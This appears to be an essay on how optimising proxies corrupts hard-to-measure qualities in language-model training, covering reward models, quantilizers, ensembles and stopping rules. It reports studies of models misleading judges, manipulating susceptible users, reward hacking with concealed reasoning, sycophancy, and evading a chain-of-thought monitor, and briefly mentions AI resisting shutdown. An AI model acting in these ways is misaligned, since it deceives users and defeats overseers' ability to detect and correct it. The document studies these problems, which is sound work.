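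Nguyen calls this *value capture*. A person with rich and subtle values enters a social setting that offers simplified versions of them, usually as numbers, and the simplified versions come to dominate the person's decisions. Students can come to care about grade averages in this way, and researchers about citation rates. Numbers have an advantage because they are easier to reason with in private and to defend in public. The harm, according to Nguyen, is that people stop adjusting their values to their own experience and adopt them "off the rack".

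Nguyen does not object to people who use a number as a rule of thumb and stay in control of it. Someone who sets a step goal, watches how it affects their life and ignores it for an evening at the opera is not value-captured.

### From step counts to training

A similar argument about training a language model has five steps:

1. Some qualities depend on context, or on someone pursuing them for their own sake.
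2. A reward has to score millions of answers by one procedure, so it must ignore most of the context.
3. Training raises whatever the procedure scores.
4. Training on a measure of such a quality therefore produces something else.
5. So developers should leave the quality out of the objective.

The first step combines two separate ideas, that tact depends on context and that friendship depends on motive. The same blunt sentence may help a surgeon and frighten a patient. A visitor who comes to the hospital to meet a weekly quota of kind acts does the same thing as a friend, but the patient would think less of the visit if they learned the reason for it.

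The point about motive applies less clearly to training. A reward selects among ways of behaving, but it need not become the trained model's aim. Natural selection favoured parents whose children survived, yet parents love their children and rarely think about how many descendants they will have. Similarly, rewarding considerate answers might produce something like real concern for the user, or only the outward signs of it. Both would get the same score, so the reward can't show which one training has produced. That is a reason to doubt the concern, but it doesn't show that the concern is fake.

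The second step follows the historian Theodore Porter, who argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that numbers suit large institutions because they are easy to communicate between people who share little background. The amount of context lost varies widely. A step count leaves out almost everything about a day, whereas a model that judges whole conversations can use every word of them. The model still lacks information from outside the text, such as what the user already knew or whether they followed the advice.

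The fifth step doesn't follow from the others. The covariance rule implies that adding a measure to the reward with a small weight pushes the quality in the right direction, as long as the measure and the quality vary together among the model's current answers. The argument therefore counts only against relying heavily on a flawed measure. A better reason for leaving a measure out is that developers can then use it to check the trained model.

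Leaving a quality out also has a drawback, which the philosopher Sasha Mudd's October 2026 essay in the magazine Aeon helps to explain. *Boards ask how a model performs* (Neely, 2026) summarises the argument. Much of AI research follows David Hume in treating reason as a tool for achieving ends that are chosen without it. Immanuel Kant wanted people to use reason to judge whether an end is worth pursuing. When developers define intelligence as optimisation, they leave that judgement to whoever controls the objective. Mudd writes that "what cannot be justified openly is smuggled in as architecture". In this way, ends that nobody has debated openly, such as profit, speed and engagement, become defaults.

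On this view, a developer who declines to reward depth because it is hard to define has still made a decision, because the remaining rewards, such as user approval, will determine how deep the answers are. Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, proposes that executives be able to name each system's objective, who chose it, what trade-offs were accepted and when it will be reviewed.

Downes (2026) admires Mudd's essay but disagrees with it in a commentary of the same title, *Why real intelligence is something more than optimisation*. Downes adds that for Hume the passions include a moral sense, which Mudd does not discuss. This matters for training because, if people judge ends partly through their reactions to particular cases, a model could use those reactions as data to learn from.

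### Learning a quality without defining it

The best defence of training for such qualities is that nobody has to define a quality to reward it. People recognise a friend's face or a grammatical sentence without being able to state the rules, and models have learned to recognise both from examples. If people can reliably tell a tactful reply from a tactless one, a reward model can learn the difference from their choices. It can also learn how tact depends on context, if the context is in the text it reads.

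This answers much of the original argument. Although the reward model that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained on writers' edits contained no definition of good prose, professional writers preferred the versions it selected. But the defence applies only to qualities people can reliably recognise, and their judgement fails in several ways.

Sometimes judges disagree because they need different things. Suppose half the users asking a medical question are beginners and half are specialists. Beginners rate a simple answer 9 and a technical one 2, specialists do the reverse, and both groups rate a middling answer 6. The simple and technical answers average 5.5, so a reward model with no information about the user will favour the middling one. If the conversation reveals the user's background, the model can be trained to give each group the answer it rates 9. Neither more context nor more data will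 resolve the disagreement when people in the same position want different things, such as a funny eulogy or a solemn one, so the developer has to decide whose judgement to follow.

Judges who are reliable on the answers they have seen can also be unreliable on the answers that training produces. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested this by having people judge answers to reading and programming questions in limited time. After preference training, the model was better at convincing these judges that its answers were right but no better at answering correctly. The judges were no less capable than before, but training had led the model to make mistakes that they were likely to miss. Giving judges more time or better tools should help, but developers then get fewer judgements for the same money.

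The hardest cases are qualities that people can judge only years later. By the time someone knows whether career advice was good, the developer will have replaced the model that gave it. Old records of advice and outcomes are of limited help because they don't show what would have happened if the person had taken a different job. Developers therefore use a proxy they can collect at once, such as the user's satisfaction at the end of the conversation.

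Even the later judgement may not be independent of the measure. John and Shelley might look back on their holiday as a success because they met their step goal every day. According to Downes, Mudd worries that people who grow used to being "predicted, nudged, ranked and served" will lose confidence in their ability to ask which ends deserve their allegiance. People might then sincerely approve of what a system had done for them, while judging it by standards that the system had helped to form. Learning from their judgements would reproduce the system's effect on them. How often this happens is an open question, but better judges and more data would not remove the difficulty.

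### Christiano's forecast

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human preferences, bases a forecast on the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep those that work. But someone helping Bob find out whether he *should* vote for Alice gets no quick result that shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing someone's feeling of uncertainty and increasing their knowledge, and between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime.

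Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap because it lets people search through enormous numbers of strategies, but only for goals whose results they can measure. Companies would raise profits at first by serving customers and eventually by manipulating them, and police would eventually lower complaints by suppressing them. For a while, people would notice such failures, improve the proxies and add restrictions. But as the systems grew more complicated, people could no longer work out the repairs by unaided reasoning. They would have to find them by trial and error too, using another measurable target. People's intentions would gradually have less influence over the future, perhaps without everyone ever agreeing that something had gone wrong.

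Later research has produced small examples of the mechanism. Neth cites work by Williams and colleagues (2025), who trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. Even when only about 2% of users responded well to manipulation, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving normally with the others. A measure averaged over all users could easily miss this. Neth also cites evidence from 2025 that language models exploit flaws in the rewards for coding and problem solving, and that their written reasoning conceals this. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a larger example, if OpenAI is right that users' ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

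Research on calibration, on the other hand, is evidence that hard-to-measure qualities can become easier to measure. One of Christiano's contrasts is between feeling certain and knowing something, and researchers have since made honest confidence a training target on questions with known answers.

OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update within days fits both views, because optimists expect people to notice and repair faults, and Christiano expects the same at first. To distinguish the views, researchers would need to find out whether faults take longer to discover as AI systems take on longer and more specialised work. The update's sycophancy was easy to notice because anyone could recognise the flattery. A flaw in a plan whose results take ten years to appear would be a better test, but that test would take years.

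### Neth's dilemma

Neth describes a dilemma for anyone who wants to make decisions by maximising a function. A *broad* utility function depends on many features of the world and so might capture everything people value, but nobody can write it down. A *narrow* one, such as profit, is easy to write down but omits much of what matters. If some omitted feature matters enough for Neth's Actual Balance condition to hold, maximising the narrow function eventually leaves things worse than they were at the start. Neth thinks this is a problem for cost-benefit analysis and for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, because both use narrow metrics. It is a greater problem for AI, where developers optimise very hard and one system's faults can affect people all over the world.

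Neth doubts that starting with preferences instead of a function avoids the dilemma. Decision theorists have proved that people whose preferences obey certain axioms choose as if they were maximising some utility function, even if they can't write it down. One such axiom is transitivity, which says that anyone who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* also prefers *a* to *c*. Neth objects that the axioms don't limit which outcomes the function can rank highly, so an AI system could obey all of them and still kill everyone. Having the system learn people's preferences seems to Neth no easier than constructing a proxy, since under suitable assumptions this is equivalent to learning their utility function.

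People can show their preferences by choosing between examples, which is far easier than writing down a function. A reward model trained on these choices approximates a broad function that nobody has written. It goes wrong on answers that nobody has compared or that mislead the people comparing them.

On the other side of the dilemma, Neth's result concerns only the long run, so it doesn't rule out optimising a proxy for a while, limiting what the optimiser may change, or replacing the proxy before it does much harm.

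### Limiting what optimisation can change

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that their results support methods that reduce an AI system's side effects. In their model, any gain on the proxy is also a gain in true utility if every omitted feature stays at its starting level and the proxy assigns the counted features the same value as true utility does. In Neth's two-feature example, an optimiser that starts at (2, 2) and cannot change *y* stops at (4, 2), where true utility is 6. It never makes the trades that would lower true utility to 4.25.

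Holding a feature fixed requires a way to detect when it changes. Nobody has to judge whether the change is good or bad, but an unmeasured quality may change without any sign. Researchers have therefore proposed penalising change in general. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) to penalise an AI system for how much the world differs from what it would have been without the system. The drift penalty in language-model training is a similar limit. But a general limit doesn't protect any particular quality, because most of the permitted change can occur in that quality. It also discourages improvements, such as a model becoming less overconfident, because it penalises good changes along with bad ones.

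Another approach is to stop training before optimizing the proxy can do harm. Karwowski and colleagues treat each reward as a direction and derive a stopping rule that doesn't require measuring the true reward. Suppose the proxy's direction is at most θ degrees from the true reward's. Any step less than 90° − θ from the proxy's direction is then less than 90° from the true reward's, so it raises both rewards. The rule is to stop training when the next step would fall outside this range.

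In the earlier example, the two rewards were about 37° apart, so the limit is 53°. Continuing along the slanted boundary from (2, 1) would mean moving at 72° to the proxy's direction, so the rule stops there and avoids the fall in the true reward. But in the version with separate limits on *x* and *y*, the next step was at 63°, so the rule would stop at (2, 1) there too and miss a large gain, because it assumes the worst true reward that θ allows. For a language model, the greater problem is that nobody knows θ. Estimating it would mean comparing the proxy with reliable judgements of what people want.

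Developers can also use several proxies at once. Coste and colleagues (2023), whom Neth cites, trained several reward models and optimised conservatively against the group, for example by using the lowest score any of them gave, so that an answer scored well only if every model rated it highly. If each of three models wrongly overrates 10% of answers, and their mistakes are independent, all three overrate only 0.1% of answers. Averaging the scores would protect less well, because one very high mistaken score could offset two low ones.

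The weak point is the assumption of independence, because reward models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues found that using groups of reward models reduced this kind of exploitation but did not eliminate it, because all the models in a group sometimes shared a fault. Neth raises the same objection to sets of economic indicators meant to replace gross domestic product. A larger set covers more of what matters but still omits whatever nobody can measure.

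Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes choosing at random among good options instead of always taking the best. A *quantilizer* starts from an ordinary way of behaving, such as a language model's answers before reinforcement learning. It ranks the answers by their proxy score and picks at random from the top share *q*, following their original probabilities. No answer can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, so the average amount of any harm can't grow by more than that factor, even if nobody has thought of the harm. If one ordinary answer in a million would be disastrous and *q* is 1%, the risk rises to at most one in 10,000.

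This works well against a rare trick. In the earlier example of 100 equally likely answers, 50 were good and one exploited a flaw to get the highest reward. Exponential reweighting gave that trick more and more weight, but the size of its lead in reward doesn't affect a quantilizer. Picking from the top half gives a good answer 98% of the time. Picking from the top 2% leaves only the trick and one good answer, so the chance of a good answer drops to 50%.

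The guarantee limits disasters that are rare in ordinary behaviour but offers little protection against common faults. If 10% of a model's ordinary answers are overconfident and these answers get the highest scores, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% will give only overconfident answers. Applying the method separately at each stage of a long task is also unsafe. With *q* at 10%, one choice can make an action 10 times as likely, but ten successive choices can make a particular sequence of actions 10 billion times as likely.

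### Acting when a quality falls

General limits may allow a quality such as calibration or depth to decline slightly in a large share of answers. The remaining methods rely on someone noticing the decline and responding to it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose revising the proxy as priorities change. At each stage, the proxy includes the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity (utility gained per unit of resource), and the optimiser leaves the others unchanged. The optimiser therefore moves resources from where they add the least utility to where they add the most.

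Suppose true utility is *x* + *y* + *z*, the constraint is 2^*x* + 2^*y* + 2^*z* ≤ 22, and the starting state is (4, 2, 1). The features use 16, 4 and 2 units of resource, and total utility is 7. A small amount of resource would add the most utility if moved to *z* and the least if moved to *x*, so the first proxy is *x* + *z*. Maximising it splits the 18 units used by *x* and *z* equally between them and raises total utility to about 8.34. Extra resource would now add the most utility if spent on *y*, so the next proxy is *x* + *y*, which raises the total to about 8.57. Further revisions would approach the best possible total, about 8.62.

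Neth points out that this requires someone to be able to measure every feature that might enter the proxy, and how much each one currently matters. The optimiser also has to hold the remaining features constant, even if nobody can measure them. If people could measure all of this, they would have little need for a proxy. The proof also relies on the compactness assumption, which Neth objects to.

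Neth still thinks revising proxies is often sensible, and uses the idea to defend people accused of moving the goalposts on AI. When a system passes a test of intelligence without having general intelligence, critics who then ask for a different test may be replacing a failed proxy.

*Chill optimisation*, Neth's own proposal, requires less information. People optimise the best proxy they have, stop if things seem to be getting worse, and look for a better proxy before starting again. They only need to know whether things are getting better or worse overall, without measuring true utility or knowing which features matter most. But the method doesn't guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement on the starting point, because the first steps might already do harm.

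Even a simple judgement of better or worse can take a lot of work. If 66% of answers are clear explanations at one stage of training and 60% at a later one, a developer must judge roughly 500 answers from each stage to be reasonably confident that the fall isn't due to chance. Judgements can also arrive too late. In the example of the 100 answers, a developer who checked at each whole unit of selection strength, and got each result one unit late, would first see a fall when average quality had already dropped from 0.66 to 0.11.

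Delay is less serious for a language model than for a school, since developers can go back to a saved version of the model but a school can't teach the same pupils again. That advantage disappears once people have acted on the model's advice. Neth also mentions that institutions may have legal reasons to keep using a failing proxy, that an AI system might resist being switched off, and that something other than the optimisation may have caused the decline, in which case stopping won't help.

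To notice a decline, developers need a measure that training hasn't distorted, and one way to get one is to keep a measure out of the objective and use it only for checking. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had a second model read a reasoning model's chain of thought for signs that it was cheating on coding tasks, and this detected a lot of cheating. When they made the second model's verdict part of the reward and trained hard against it, the reasoning model kept cheating, but its chain of thought stopped revealing the intention to cheat.

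A checking measure also loses value when developers use it to choose between models, as with the fifty versions ranked by experts. If all fifty are equally good and the measure's random error has a standard deviation of 2 points, luck alone will put the highest score about 4.5 points above the average. A pass mark has a similar problem. If a bad version has a 5% chance of passing, a developer who keeps training bad versions until one passes has a better than even chance of getting a pass within fourteen attempts.

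Developers can reduce this problem by looking for the cause of a low score. If calibration fell after they introduced a new reward, they can remove that reward and leave the calibration measure out of training. They will still be choosing partly by the measure, but one informed correction selects for the measure's errors much less than picking the best of fifty versions does.
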